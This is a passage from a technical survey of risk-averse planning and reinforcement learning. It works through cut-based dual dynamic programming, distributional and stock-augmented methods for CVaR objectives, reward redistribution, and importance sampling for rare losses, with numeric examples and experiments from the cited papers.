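Reservoir problems have more structure than the workshop problem. Water levels and releases are continuous, and the average of two feasible plans is also feasible, so if rewards are concave, the best value is a concave function of the stored water. Such a function lies below each of its tangents, so it can be approximated from above by the lowest of many straight lines or planes, called cuts. If the aim is to minimise costs instead, the value function is convex and the cuts lie below it.

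Stochastic dual dynamic programming, which Pereira and Pinto published in 1991 for energy planning, places these cuts where simulated paths go. Each round has two passes:

1. In the forward pass, the algorithm simulates a path of inflows, makes the best decisions according to the current cuts, and records the water levels.
2. In the backward pass, it returns to each recorded level and solves a small linear program for every possible next inflow. Each program gives a value and the worth of one more unit of water. The algorithm combines them into a new cut for the step before.

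A risk-averse objective changes only the way of combining them. Suppose an operator must supply 10 units of electricity at the last step. Each unit of water generates one unit of electricity. One plant can supply up to 5 more units at a cost of 2 each, and another supplies the rest at 10 each. The reservoir holds 4 units of water, and the inflow is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The objective is half the mean cost plus half the CVaR of the worst 50% of outcomes.

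| Inflow | Value at storage 4 | Worth of one more unit | True probability | Weight in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The dry outcome makes up the whole worst half, so its weight is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1=0.75$. The weighted value is −16 and the weighted slope is 8, which gives the cut

$$\text{value of storage }x\ \le\ -16+8\,(x-4).$$

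The cut has a slope of 8, while an operator who cared only about the mean would get a slope of 6, so the risk-averse operator has more reason to save water. The cut matches the true value of −8 at a storage of 5, but at 6 it gives 0 when the true value is −6.

The cut is valid at every storage level because the risk measure gives the lowest weighted average that an adversary can achieve by choosing the weights. Keeping the weights from $x=4$ therefore cannot underestimate the true value at other levels, and replacing each outcome's concave value with its tangent cannot lower the estimate.

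*Hydroassets Portfolio Management for Intraday Electricity Trading* (2015) reports that the method became prominent in the 1990s and that researchers later added risk measures to the objective. *Risk Directed Importance Sampling in Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming* (2020) cites risk-averse versions by Philpott and de Matos (2012) and by Shapiro and colleagues (2013). In hydro-thermal scheduling, an operator combines reservoirs with fuel-burning plants and pays a penalty for unmet demand. For a risk-averse version of this problem with finitely many inflow scenarios, *A Study of Distributionally Robust Multistage Stochastic Optimization* (2017) proves that the forward pass produces an optimal solution with probability 1 after enough rounds.

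*A Multicut Approach to Compute Upper Bounds for Risk-Averse SDDP* (2023) uses the same equal mix of mean and 50% CVaR on systems with 2, 4 and 38 reservoirs. The largest has 136 hydro plants and 202 thermal plants. With 100 levels for each of its reservoirs, a table would need $10^{76}$ states. The paper addresses when the algorithm should stop. The cuts always give an optimistic bound. When the objective is the mean, the average return over simulated runs estimates what the current policy earns, and the algorithm can stop once the two values are close. The totals from simulated runs do not determine a nested value, so a risk-averse problem needs another way to compute the second bound.

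### Why cuts exclude VaR

Coherent measures keep the value function concave, but VaR does not. Suppose an owner divides ten spare parts between two depots. With probability 0.05 only the parts at the first depot are useful, with probability 0.05 only the parts at the second are useful, and otherwise all ten are useful. At $\alpha=0.08$, VaR ignores the worse of the two bad outcomes and equals the larger of the two stocks. It is 10 if all the parts go to one depot and 5 if the owner splits them evenly. A valid cut is a straight line that never falls below the true value, so it must be at least 10 at both extremes and therefore at least 10 at the even split, where the true value is 5.

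All-or-nothing decisions cause the same problem. An operator who must switch a plant fully on or off can't run the average of two plans, so the value function may no longer be concave.

### The number of cuts

Cuts avoid the need for a grid, but the number required can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. For example, a tangent to the concave function $-\lVert x\rVert^2$ is too high by the squared distance from the point where it touches, so it is accurate to within 0.01 only up to a distance of 0.1. Achieving this accuracy throughout a cube with sides of length 1 takes five tangents for one variable and at least $5^d$ for $d$ variables, which is 625 for four reservoirs and about $4\times10^{26}$ for 38. The method is practical on large systems because it needs accuracy only near the water levels that good policies reach.

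Rainfall patterns can add variables to the state. The cuts are valid for every path only if the next inflow depends on nothing outside the state. If wet months tend to follow wet months, the state must therefore include past inflows. Adding one past inflow for each of 38 reservoirs doubles the number of state variables to 76.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Main assumptions | What it avoids | What can still grow |
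|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value iteration | Simulator for any state; functions that fit each update well | Table of states | Effect of fitting error as γ approaches 1; samples as α falls |
| Temporal-difference learning | Fixed policy; γ√c below 1 | Table of states | Error without a guarantee once γ√c reaches 1 |
| Linear Q-learning (Ruszczyński and Zhang) | Risk linear in known features | Table of states | Regret, exponentially with the horizon |
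| Dual dynamic programming | Concave problem; few random outcomes per step | Grids of states and actions | Number of cuts, with the number of state variables |

Large numbers of actions remain a separate problem. Fitted value iteration tries every action in each sampled state, and the workshop has about a million joint actions to try. The vehicle experiment avoided this because its value function was linear in the state, so a linear program could find the best movements without listing them. Dual dynamic programming also avoids listing actions, by using its cuts in a linear program. The workshop's choices are all-or-nothing, so searching them without a full list would require an integer program.

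## Does learning the whole distribution of returns help?

The value functions so far hold one number for each state or state-action pair. Distributional reinforcement learning instead estimates the full probability distribution of the future return. This is useful for risk-sensitive problems because the mean, VaR and CVaR can all be computed from it. But this distribution leaves out the rewards already received, and the best policy for static CVaR may depend on them.

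### The distributional Bellman equation

Let $Z(s,a)$ be the random return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a fixed policy $\pi$ afterwards. It satisfies

$$Z(s,a)\ \overset{D}{=}\ R+\gamma Z\big(S',\pi(S')\big),$$

where $R$ and $S'$ are the random reward and next state, and $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution. Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy.

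When $\gamma<1$, repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting estimates makes them converge to the correct distributions. Each round shrinks the largest Wasserstein distance between an estimate and its correct distribution by a factor of $\gamma$. When the learner also chooses the action with the best mean, the means still converge but the distributions may not. Two actions can have the same mean and very different spreads, so the estimate may keep switching between their distributions.

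A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so it needs an approximation. The fixed-grid method, which Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos introduced in 2017, stores a probability for each of a fixed set of returns. When a return falls between two grid points, the method divides its probability between those points. For example, running the good machine with two steps left gives a return of 20 with probability 0.9 and 12 with probability 0.1. On a grid with a spacing of 5, the method splits the 0.1 probability of 12 into 0.06 at 10 and 0.04 at 15. This keeps the mean at 19.2 but lowers the CVaR of the worst 5% from 12 to 10.

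The quantile method fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It stores $N$ quantiles at the levels $\tau_i=(i-\tfrac12)/N$, and each represents $1/N$ of the probability. With $N=10$, the machine's quantiles are 12 and nine copies of 20, and the two lowest average 16, the correct CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$. But the quantiles can miss rare outcomes. With 100 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.005, so an outcome with a probability below 0.5% affects none of them, no matter how bad it is.

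### One quantile-regression step

After a transition, every stored quantile of the next state gives a target, which is the reward plus $\gamma$ times that quantile. The learner moves each estimate $\theta_i$ by

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\eta\,\big(\tau_i-\text{share of targets below }\theta_i\big).$$

This is a gradient step on the quantile-regression loss, which weights the absolute error by $\tau_i$ when the target is above the estimate and by $1-\tau_i$ when it is below.

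Suppose the coin that pays 0 or 5 is followed by the gamble on 0 or 8. We use four quantiles, the estimates for the gamble are already correct at 0, 0, 8 and 8, and $\eta=0.8$. If the coin pays 5, the targets are 5, 5, 13 and 13. The third estimate shown below is 9. Half the targets are less than 9, so the estimate rises by $0.8\,(0.625-0.5)=0.1$.

| Level | Current estimate | After a coin result of 5 | After a coin result of 0 | Correct value |
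|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 4 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 0.625 | 9 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 8 |
| 0.875 | 12 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 13 |

Averaged over the two coin results, every estimate moves towards its correct value. In large problems, a neural network takes the state as input and outputs the quantiles for each action.

### Why choosing by CVaR in each state fails

Early risk-sensitive versions changed only the choice of action, taking in each state the action whose estimated distribution had the best CVaR. Moghimi and Ku (2025) note in *Beyond CVaR* that the work introducing this rule did not analyse the resulting policies. Lim and Malik (2022) show in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that in general these policies optimise neither static nor nested CVaR.

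One of their examples concerns the static objective. With probability ½, the process pays 1 and ends. Otherwise it pays nothing and moves to a state where the player chooses between a certain 0.01 and a fair gamble on 0 or 1. At $\alpha=0.4$, the gamble has a CVaR of 0 in that state, so the rule takes the certain payment. The CVaR of the whole return is then 0.01. If the player gambles instead, the return is 0 with probability ¼ and 1 otherwise, and its CVaR is

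$$\frac{0.25\times0+0.15\times1}{0.4}=0.375.$$

The best policy here needs no memory, because the player reaches the choice only after earning nothing. The rule still misses it.

In another example, for the nested objective, the player chooses between a certain 0.01 and a gamble with up to two coin flips. The first flip either guarantees 1 or leads to a second flip that pays 0 or 1. The stored distribution for the gamble is again 0 with probability ¼ and 1 otherwise, so the rule selects the gamble. But the second flip has a nested value of 0, which makes the whole gamble worth 0, so the certain 0.01 is better under the nested objective.

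The rule passes whole distributions backwards, whereas the nested recursion replaces them with risk values. Unlike the static objective, it selects each future action as if the player had earned nothing yet. In the coin example, a player following the rule plays safe after both results and gets a CVaR of 3 instead of 4, however accurate the estimates are.

Lim and Malik also test a problem with three steps and a discount factor of 0.9. At each step, a risky action has a mean reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a cautious one has a mean reward of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. At $\alpha=0.7$, the cautious action has the better CVaR at the last step, 0.60 against 0.50, and the rule then selects it at the earlier steps too. The whole return then has a CVaR of 1.86, compared with 1.93 for always taking the risky action. Independent gains and losses partly cancel over three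 steps, so the risky action can be better for the whole return even when it is worse for a single step.

### A partial repair

Lim and Malik's own method starts each episode with the $\alpha$-quantile of the estimated return as a target, and subtracts rewards from it as in the budget method. At each step, it picks the action whose stored distribution has the smallest expected shortfall below the remaining target. In their first example, the initial target is 1. If the agent has earned nothing, the expected shortfall is 0.5 for the gamble and 0.99 for the certain payment, so the method correctly chooses the gamble.

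Lim and Malik's method still stores only one distribution for each state and action. If later choices depend on the target, this distribution has to blend the results of different targets. Lim and Malik therefore limit their theory to problems with a unique best CVaR policy that depends only on the state. Under a further condition on the targets, the correct distributions do not change when the method updates them. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) also points out that it is not known whether the method converges to them from other starting points. That paper adds that the target comes from the learned distribution, so errors in that distribution can lead to the wrong policy.

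In a test on when to exercise stock options, the method had a better CVaR than the per-state rule on both simulated and real prices, especially at low $\alpha$. It also had a better CVaR overall on the Atari game Asterix, with $\alpha=0.25$ and three training runs. On Asterix, the per-state rule did worse than an ordinary learner on both the mean and CVaR.

### Adding the stock to the state

The complete repair is to store a separate distribution for each value of the remaining target. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, do this with a number $c$ called the stock, which is the budget with its sign reversed. After a reward $r$, the stock becomes

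$$c'=\frac{c+r}{\gamma}.$$

Let $G_t$ be the return from step $t$ onwards. Unrolling the update gives

$$c_t+G_t=\gamma^{-t}\,(c_0+G_0).$$

The stock $c$ plus the future return $G$ therefore always equals the quantity the decision-maker cares about times a known factor. The method stores the distribution of $G$ for each pair $(s,c)$ and chooses the action that gives $c+G$ the best score.

This works over a finite horizon exactly when the score has two properties. First, mixing distributions in the same proportions must not reverse their order, which is a form of the independence property that Marthe and colleagues identified. Second, multiplying two returns by $\gamma$ must not reverse their order. The second property always holds without discounting.

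The mean of any function $f(c+G)$ has the first property. It has the second if some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$f(\gamma x)=\kappa f(x)+(1-\kappa)f(0)\quad\text{for all }x.$$

For an infinite discounted horizon, the guarantee also requires the score to change at a bounded rate when the distribution changes. Ávila Pires and colleagues do not know whether this condition is necessary in the form they use.

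| Objective | f(x) | Finite, undiscounted | Finite, discounted | Infinite, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest expected shortfall | min(x, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average distance from target | −\|x\| | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average squared distance | −x² | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Highest probability of beating the target | 1 if x > 0, else 0 | Yes | Yes | Can fail |
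| Highest probability of beating it by a margin m | 1 if x > m, else 0 | Yes | Can fail | Can fail |

A two-action problem shows how the method can fail with an infinite horizon. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, and the other is to wait, which gives no reward. The player wants to maximise the probability of a positive discounted return. Waiting once and then collecting still gives a positive return, so the two actions tie at every step. A policy that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never collects the reward.

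When the infinite-horizon guarantee applies, the score's error shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^n$ over $n$ rounds. The distributions may keep changing if several are equally good.

CVaR violates independence, so it is not in the table and still needs the budget method's search, here over starting stocks. Ávila Pires and colleagues state that if the policy's expected shortfall is within $\epsilon$ of the best for every stock, and the grid of starting stocks has spacing $\epsilon$, the loss of CVaR is at most $4\epsilon$. This bound seems to lack a factor of $1/\alpha$. For example, the expected shortfalls of a certain 0 and a gamble that loses 1 with probability 0.01 differ by at most 0.01 for every target, but at $\alpha=0.01$ their CVaRs are 0 and −1.

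### What the distribution adds to the stock

Marthe and colleagues showed that without the stock, a recursion that stores full distributions can optimise only the mean and exponential utilities. Adding the stock makes many more objectives possible, but most of them do not need the distributions. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that whenever $f$ meets the conditions above, an ordinary recursion with a suitable reward optimises the same objective while storing one number per state and stock. The only further requirement is that this reward has a bounded mean. Both methods can therefore optimise CVaR.

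Learning the distribution helps with some objectives that cannot be written as the mean of a function of the return. One example is an objective that equals 1 if the return is certain to be non-negative and 0 otherwise. Distributional dynamic programming can optimise this objective over a finite horizon without discounting, and no choice of reward on the augmented states can reproduce it. A stored distribution also lets the decision-maker evaluate the same policy on several objectives without more learning.

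### A deep agent with a stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues introduce DηN, a quantile network that combines the stock with its processed image of the state. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated mean of $f(c+G)$. A single trained agent can pursue many targets because the user sets the target through the starting stock.

Their first tests use a four-by-four grid in which one corner gives a reward of 2 per visit and another gives a reward of −1. The agent aims for a target return, using $f(x)=-|x|$. For eight targets between −8 and 7, the average error over 30 training runs was at most 0.15.

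In the CVaR test, the agent chooses between a safe exit worth 1 and an exit worth 3 behind cells that subtract 2 half the time. As $\alpha$ fell, the same agent chose the safe exit more often. But the risky route gives about 3 or 1, so its worst half is almost as good as the safe exit, and the test shows little about how much the method can improve CVaR. The agent also sometimes ended with nothing, which is never optimal. Estimation errors can make every action appear to have no shortfall, and the agent then acts at random. While it does, dividing by $\gamma$ enlarges the remaining target at each step until the agent can no longer reach it.

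The largest test uses the video game Pong, where the agent aims for a chosen discounted score difference over 25 seconds of play. The table gives averages over 12 training runs.

| Target | Average result | Average distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

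Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the agent missed the target of 4 because its training data contained too few high scores. They needed a technique called stock editing to obtain these results. The stock does not affect the game, so a transition observed with one stock is also valid for any other. The agent can therefore recompute the stocks in stored data and learn from that data again. The Pong test shows that an agent can use a stock when its input is images, but the objective was to reach a target score, not to limit bad outcomes.

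### Spreading the shortfall over the steps

In the original budget recursion, the only cost is the shortfall at the end. This slows learning from samples, though it causes no trouble when the transition probabilities are known. For example, if Q-learning over 20 steps starts from a table of zeros, only the last step can produce a nonzero value in the first episode. Each later episode can carry that information back at most one step, so it reaches the first decision in the twentieth episode at the earliest, and usually much later.

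Chávez and Li remove the delay with a telescoping sum. Let $x_t$ be the total cost before step $t$, with $x_0=0$ and $x_{t+1}=x_t+c_t$, and let $f$ be the function of the final total that the decision-maker wants to minimise on average. Then

$$f(x_T)=f(0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[f(x_t+c_t)-f(x_t)\big],$$

because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The decision-maker can therefore charge

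$$f(x+c)-f(x)$$

at each step. The sum differs from the original objective only by the constant $f(0)$, so every policy keeps its rank.

Suppose the costs are 3, 4 and 5, and $f$ is the amount by which the total exceeds 5. The running totals are 3, 7 and 12, with excesses of 0, 2 and 7. The charge at each step is the increase in the excess, so the charges are 0, 2 and 5, which add up to the final excess of 7.

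For rewards and a remaining budget $b$, the same idea credits each reward with the amount by which it reduces the shortfall:

$$\tilde r=b^+-(b-r)^+.$$

A positive reward earns credit only up to the amount still needed to reach the target. In the coin example with a starting budget of 8, a first reward of 5 earns a credit of 5 and leaves a budget of 3. The safe payment then earns 3, while the gamble earns 0 or 3, an average of 1.5. After a first reward of 0, the budget is still 8, so the safe payment earns 3 and the gamble earns 4 on average. In both cases, the action with the higher average credit at the last step is the right one.

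Each charge is also at most $L$ if a step costs at most 1 and the slope of $f$ is at most $L$. This bound lets Chávez and Li use standard methods for ordinary MDPs to analyze sample sizes. For CVaR, $L$ is $1/\alpha$, because the formula divides the shortfall by $\alpha$.

### Reward redistribution for CVaR

Muni and colleagues develop this credit for static CVaR with discounting and an infinite horizon, where the original method's final shortfall never arrives. Written with a budget, their recursion is

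$$V(s,b)=\max_a\Big\{b^+-(b-r)^++\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V\Big(s',\frac{b-r}{\gamma}\Big)\Big\},\qquad r=r(s,a).$$

The solution is the largest expected reduction in shortfall, $\mathbb{E}[b^+-(b-X)^+]$. The terms still cancel with discounting, because $\gamma$ times the next budget is exactly $b-r$. The best CVaR from the starting state $s_0$ is

$$\max_b\Big\{b-\frac{b^+}{\alpha}+\frac{V(s_0,b)}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

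Muni and colleagues illustrate the credits with a discount factor of 0.5, a starting budget of 0, and rewards of 1, −3, 1 and then zeros.

| Step | Reward | Budget before the reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

At step 1, the player's surplus of 2 covers part of the loss of 3, so only the remaining 1 counts. The discounted credits add up to $-0.5+0.25=-0.25$. This equals the discounted return, which is 0.25 below the target of 0.

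The solution never exceeds $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, because the shortfall cannot change by more than the size of the return. When the recursion updates two functions, the credits are the same for both, so the largest gap between them becomes at most $\gamma$ times what it was. The recursion therefore has exactly one bounded solution and converges to it from any bounded starting function, including the zero function, where the original recursion gets stuck.

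To make the table finite, Muni and colleagues round the budget to a uniform grid with spacing $\Delta$. If no reward is positive, rounding the budget up gives a lower bound on the best CVaR, and rounding it down gives an upper bound. Subtracting a constant from every reward makes any bounded problem fit this condition. Each bound is within

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

of the best CVaR. In their main experiment $\gamma=0.9$ and 5,000 levels cover the range from −110 to 110, so $\Delta$ is about 0.044. The guaranteed error is about 0.4 at $\alpha=1$ but 8 at $\alpha=0.05$.

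They also give a Q-learning version. After each transition it updates every budget level, because it can compute each level's next budget from the reward. This is the same idea as stock editing. Under the usual step-size conditions, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the solution on the grid if the learner tries every action infinitely often in every original state, even if it does not reach every budget level.

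In the experiment, a robot crosses a map of 20 cells. Each step costs 1, or 10 in a crater, and a quarter of moves go in an unintended direction. Muni and colleagues trained the Q-learning version ten times for 75,000 episodes and tested the policies on 10,000 runs at each risk level. As $\alpha$ fell, the robot took a longer route and entered fewer craters. At low $\alpha$, it had a better CVaR than the policy with the best mean. Q-learning closely matched the method with known probabilities, except for $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best policy switches from one route to the other.

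With four actions, the table for this small map already has 400,000 entries. Muni and colleagues leave combining their recursion with neural networks to future work.

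## How can simulation be directed towards rare losses?

The sample-based methods all need bad outcomes to learn from, but plain simulation produces few of them. At $\alpha=0.01$, 1,000 samples contain about 10 outcomes from the worst 1%, and there is a $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$ probability that a batch of 100 contains none. In a tabular method, this shortage occurs separately for every state, action and step.

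### How precision depends on the level

Suppose the VaR of a return is known to be $v$. The usual estimate of CVaR from $n$ samples is then

$$v-\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n (v-X_i)^+.$$

The shortfall $(v-X)^+$ is positive with probability $\alpha$. Among the worst outcomes, let its mean be $m$ and its variance $s^2$. Over all outcomes its mean is $\alpha m$ and its mean square is $\alpha(s^2+m^2)$, so its variance is $\alpha s^2+\alpha(1-\alpha)m^2$. Dividing by $\alpha^2n$ gives the variance of the estimate:

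$$\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)\,m^2}{\alpha n}.$$

The denominator is the expected number of tail samples. In practice $v$ must be estimated from the same samples, but this makes no difference when $n$ is large, because the CVaR formula is flat near the best threshold. Sun and Hong (2010), in *Asymptotic representations for importance-sampling estimators...*, prove this for returns with a positive, smooth density around the VaR.

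For a normally distributed return with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives the following.

| Worst share | Expected tail samples in 1,000 | Standard error with 1,000 samples | Samples needed, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 1,000 | 0.032 | 1 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.037 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.061 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.145 | 21 |

If losses are normally distributed, moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 6. If the probability of a loss above $x$ falls only as $1/x^3$, the factor is about 47, because the losses in the tail also become larger and more spread out.

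### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws rare outcomes more often than they occur and gives each a smaller weight. If $p$ is the true density and $q$ the sampling density, then for any function $h$

$$\mathbb{E}_p[h(Z)]=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[h(Z)\,\frac{p(Z)}{q(Z)}\Big].$$

The ratio $p/q$ is called the likelihood ratio. For discrete outcomes, probabilities take the place of densities.

Suppose the return is −500 if there is an outage, which has probability 0.002, and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha=0.01$ the VaR is 0 and the CVaR is $-0.002\times500/0.01=-100$. Plain simulation estimates the CVaR as an average in which each outage counts as −50,000 and every other sample as 0. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is 71, and with probability 0.135 there is no outage and the estimate is 0.

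If we instead draw outages half the time, each has the likelihood ratio $0.002/0.5=0.004$ and adds −200 to the sum. The average is still −100, but the standard error falls to 3.2. Plain simulation would need about 500,000 samples to reach the same standard error.

The same idea works for a continuous return. In the normal example at $\alpha=0.01$, drawing from a normal density centred at −2.5 instead of 0 cuts the standard error from 0.145 to 0.012. Sun and Hong show that an improvement is guaranteed for large samples if the likelihood ratio stays below 1 throughout the tail. The condition is the same for VaR and CVaR, so one sampling density can serve both. Hong, Hu and Liu (2014), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*, review other ways to reduce the variance, such as control variates and stratified sampling, but find importance sampling particularly attractive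 because many practical problems involve rare events.

### The ideal density and very large weights

The best sampling density is proportional to $|h(z)|\,p(z)$, so it favours outcomes that are both likely and important. If $h$ never changes sign, every weighted sample equals the exact answer. In the outage example, every draw is an outage and every weighted sample is −100. In general, however, scaling the density so that its total probability is 1 requires the average that the simulation is meant to find.

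A poor sampling density can give worse estimates than ordinary simulation. Suppose storms and equipment faults each cause an outage with probability 0.001. An analyst who has thought only of storms chooses a sampling density that produces storms with probability 0.5 and faults with probability 0.00001. A fault then has a likelihood ratio of 100. In 99% of runs with 1,000 samples, no fault appears and the estimate is close to −50, with an apparent standard error of 1.6. In most of the remaining runs, one fault appears and the estimate is about −5,050. The method is still unbiased, but the estimate from a typical run is half the true risk and appears precise.

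One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the samples from the true distribution. If the share is 10%, no likelihood ratio can exceed 10.

### Risk-directed sampling

In a Markov decision process, $h$ depends on the values of later states, which the algorithm is still estimating. Jiang and Powell therefore learn the sampling density together with the values. They call this risk-directed sampling and add it to their algorithm for nested risk, which keeps a table of thresholds $u$ alongside the table of values.

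Their experiments use a mixture of the mean and CVaR, with weight $\lambda$ on CVaR. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the entropic parameter.) Let $z$ be the random input at one step, and let $Y(z)$ be the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The target for the value update is

$$H(z)=(1-\lambda)\,Y(z)+\lambda\Big[u-\tfrac1\alpha\big(u-Y(z)\big)^+\Big].$$

In *Risk-Neutral and Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming Methods for Bidding*, Jiang and Powell (2016) attribute the plain algorithm's volatility to rare bad events combined with the large factor $1/\alpha$. For example, with $\lambda=0.5$, $\alpha=0.01$ and a threshold of −555, an outcome of 0 gives a target of about −278, while an outcome of −1,000 gives about −23,000.

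The analyst first chooses a set of densities $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_K$. For each state, action and step, the algorithm learns non-negative coefficients $\theta_k$ so that

$$\sum_k\theta_k\varphi_k(z)\approx|H(z)|\,p(z).$$

At each visit, it does the following:

1. Draw an input from the true distribution and update the threshold as before.
2. Draw a second input $z$ from the current mixture. The probability of using density $k$ is $\theta_k$ divided by the sum of the coefficients.
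3. Multiply the target $H(z)$ by the likelihood ratio $p(z)/q(z)$, where $q$ is the density of the mixture, and update the value.
4. Adjust the coefficients to improve the fit at $z$.

The last step is a gradient step on the squared error of the fit:

$$\theta_k\leftarrow\Big[\theta_k+\beta\Big(|H(z)|\,p(z)-\sum_j\theta_j\varphi_j(z)\Big)\varphi_k(z)\,\frac{c}{q(z)}\Big]^+.$$

Here $\beta$ is a step size and $c$ is the uniform density on a large bounded region. The factor $c/q(z)$ corrects for the uneven sampling, so that errors count equally across that region.

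Suppose the mixture combines the true density, with coefficient 1, and a density concentrated on bad outcomes, with coefficient 0.2. At the sampled input their heights are 0.01 and 0.4, and $H=-50$. The weighted sum should be $50\times0.01=0.5$ but is only $0.01+0.08=0.09$, so both coefficients rise, the second by 40 times as much as the first. Dividing 0.09 by the sum of the original coefficients, 1.2, gives a mixture density of 0.075, so the likelihood ratio is $0.01/0.075\approx0.133$. The value update therefore uses −6.7 instead of −50.

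Jiang and Powell use redirected samples only for the value update, because the values converge more slowly than the thresholds. But the thresholds also depend on rare outcomes, and Sun and Hong's result suggests that redirected samples could help the threshold update too.

Jiang and Powell prove that the values still converge with probability 1 and at the same $1/n$ rate as in the plain algorithm. They do not prove that the constant in the rate is smaller, so the evidence for a speed-up is experimental. The coefficients converge to those that the same least-squares fit would give if the correct values and thresholds were known in advance.

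This limit is the best fit to the ideal shape, which need not be the mixture with the lowest variance. The variance depends on

$$\int\frac{H(z)^2\,p(z)^2}{q(z)}\,dz,$$

which can be huge if $q$ is too small somewhere. A squared-error fit hardly notices a small absolute gap there. The proof rules out the worst cases by assuming that every possible mixture has heavy enough tails to keep the mean square of the weighted targets bounded.

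### The energy-storage experiment

Jiang and Powell test the method on a battery used both for backup power and for trading electricity. The battery stores up to six units. At each of 12 steps, the owner sets a buying price and a selling price between 0 and 500, in increments of 50, before seeing the market price. The owner then buys one unit if the market price is below the buying price, or sells one if it is above the selling price. The market price has a heavy-tailed (lognormal) distribution whose mean varies between 50 and 150.

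An owner who sells too much energy risks a penalty when the backup is needed. The penalty is 500 times a random shortage, and the probability of incurring it depends on the stored energy.

| Units stored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a penalty | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The objective is the nested mixture of the mean and the CVaR of the worst 1%. Jiang and Powell report about 7,000 states, which seems to count combinations of battery level, prices and step, since the battery has only seven levels. The sampling mixture consists of the true density and nine normal densities on a grid over the price and the shortage variable.

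At the last step, with an empty battery, prices of 150 and 300 and $\lambda=0.5$, the correct value is about −387. In a representative run with directed sampling, the estimate is close to this value after about 2,500 visits. Without directed sampling, it does not settle until near the end of 5,000 visits. The recursion carries these errors back to earlier steps. After 5 million iterations, the estimated values at the first step closely resemble the optimal ones with directed sampling, but not without it.

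Directed sampling also gives better policies for all five values of $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.6, especially in the early iterations. The advantage shrinks as $\lambda$ falls, because the objective depends less on the rare penalties, and for $\lambda\le0.3$ the two versions are practically indistinguishable.

| CPU time in minutes | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without directed sampling | 810 | 816 | 811 |
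| With directed sampling | 926 | 990 | 974 |
| Backward recursion on 50,000 samples per step | 2,120 | 2,164 | 2,073 |

Jiang and Powell compare the two learning algorithms at equal numbers of iterations. At $\lambda=0.5$, directed sampling takes 21% longer, so the plain version could run about a fifth more iterations in the same time. These extra iterations would narrow directed sampling's advantage but are unlikely to eliminate it early in the run.

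The comparison with the backward recursion is less informative because that recursion computes each CVaR with a linear program, and Jiang and Powell say that the solver had difficulty with so many samples. The CVaR of 50,000 numbers is the average of the lowest 500, which sorting finds almost immediately. Doing this for 7,000 table entries means processing about 350 million numbers, which takes minutes on an ordinary computer. On a problem this small, neither learning algorithm is likely to beat a well-written recursion.

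### Where directed sampling may not help

A test on one small battery cannot show how the method behaves on large problems. Each table entry needs ten coefficients as well as its threshold and value. A grid with three normal densities per random variable has 9 densities for two variables but 59,049 for ten. The dangerous region was also easy to anticipate, because every penalty comes from a low value of one variable, and the grid included densities centred there. A fixed sampling density aimed at the same region might have done as well, but Jiang and Powell do not test one.

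The ten densities also violate the assumption about heavy tails. A normal density falls off faster than the lognormal price distribution, so a mixture of normal densities alone would give some very high prices enormous weights. The lighter tails do no harm as long as the true density keeps a reasonable share of the mixture, but the update can reduce the true density's coefficient to zero.

Most importantly, the likelihood ratio requires the true density $p$, so a learner cannot use the method if it has only historical data or a simulator whose inputs it cannot control. For such cases, Jiang and Powell suggest step sizes that adapt to the observed data. These can stabilize the estimates but cannot produce rare events missing from the data.

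### Evaluating a policy over many steps

Importance sampling can also evaluate a finished policy. In risk-averse dual dynamic programming, it can provide the pessimistic bound that the cuts do not. Kozmík and Morton (2014), in *Evaluating policies in risk-averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, construct such a bound for a nested mixture of the mean and CVaR.

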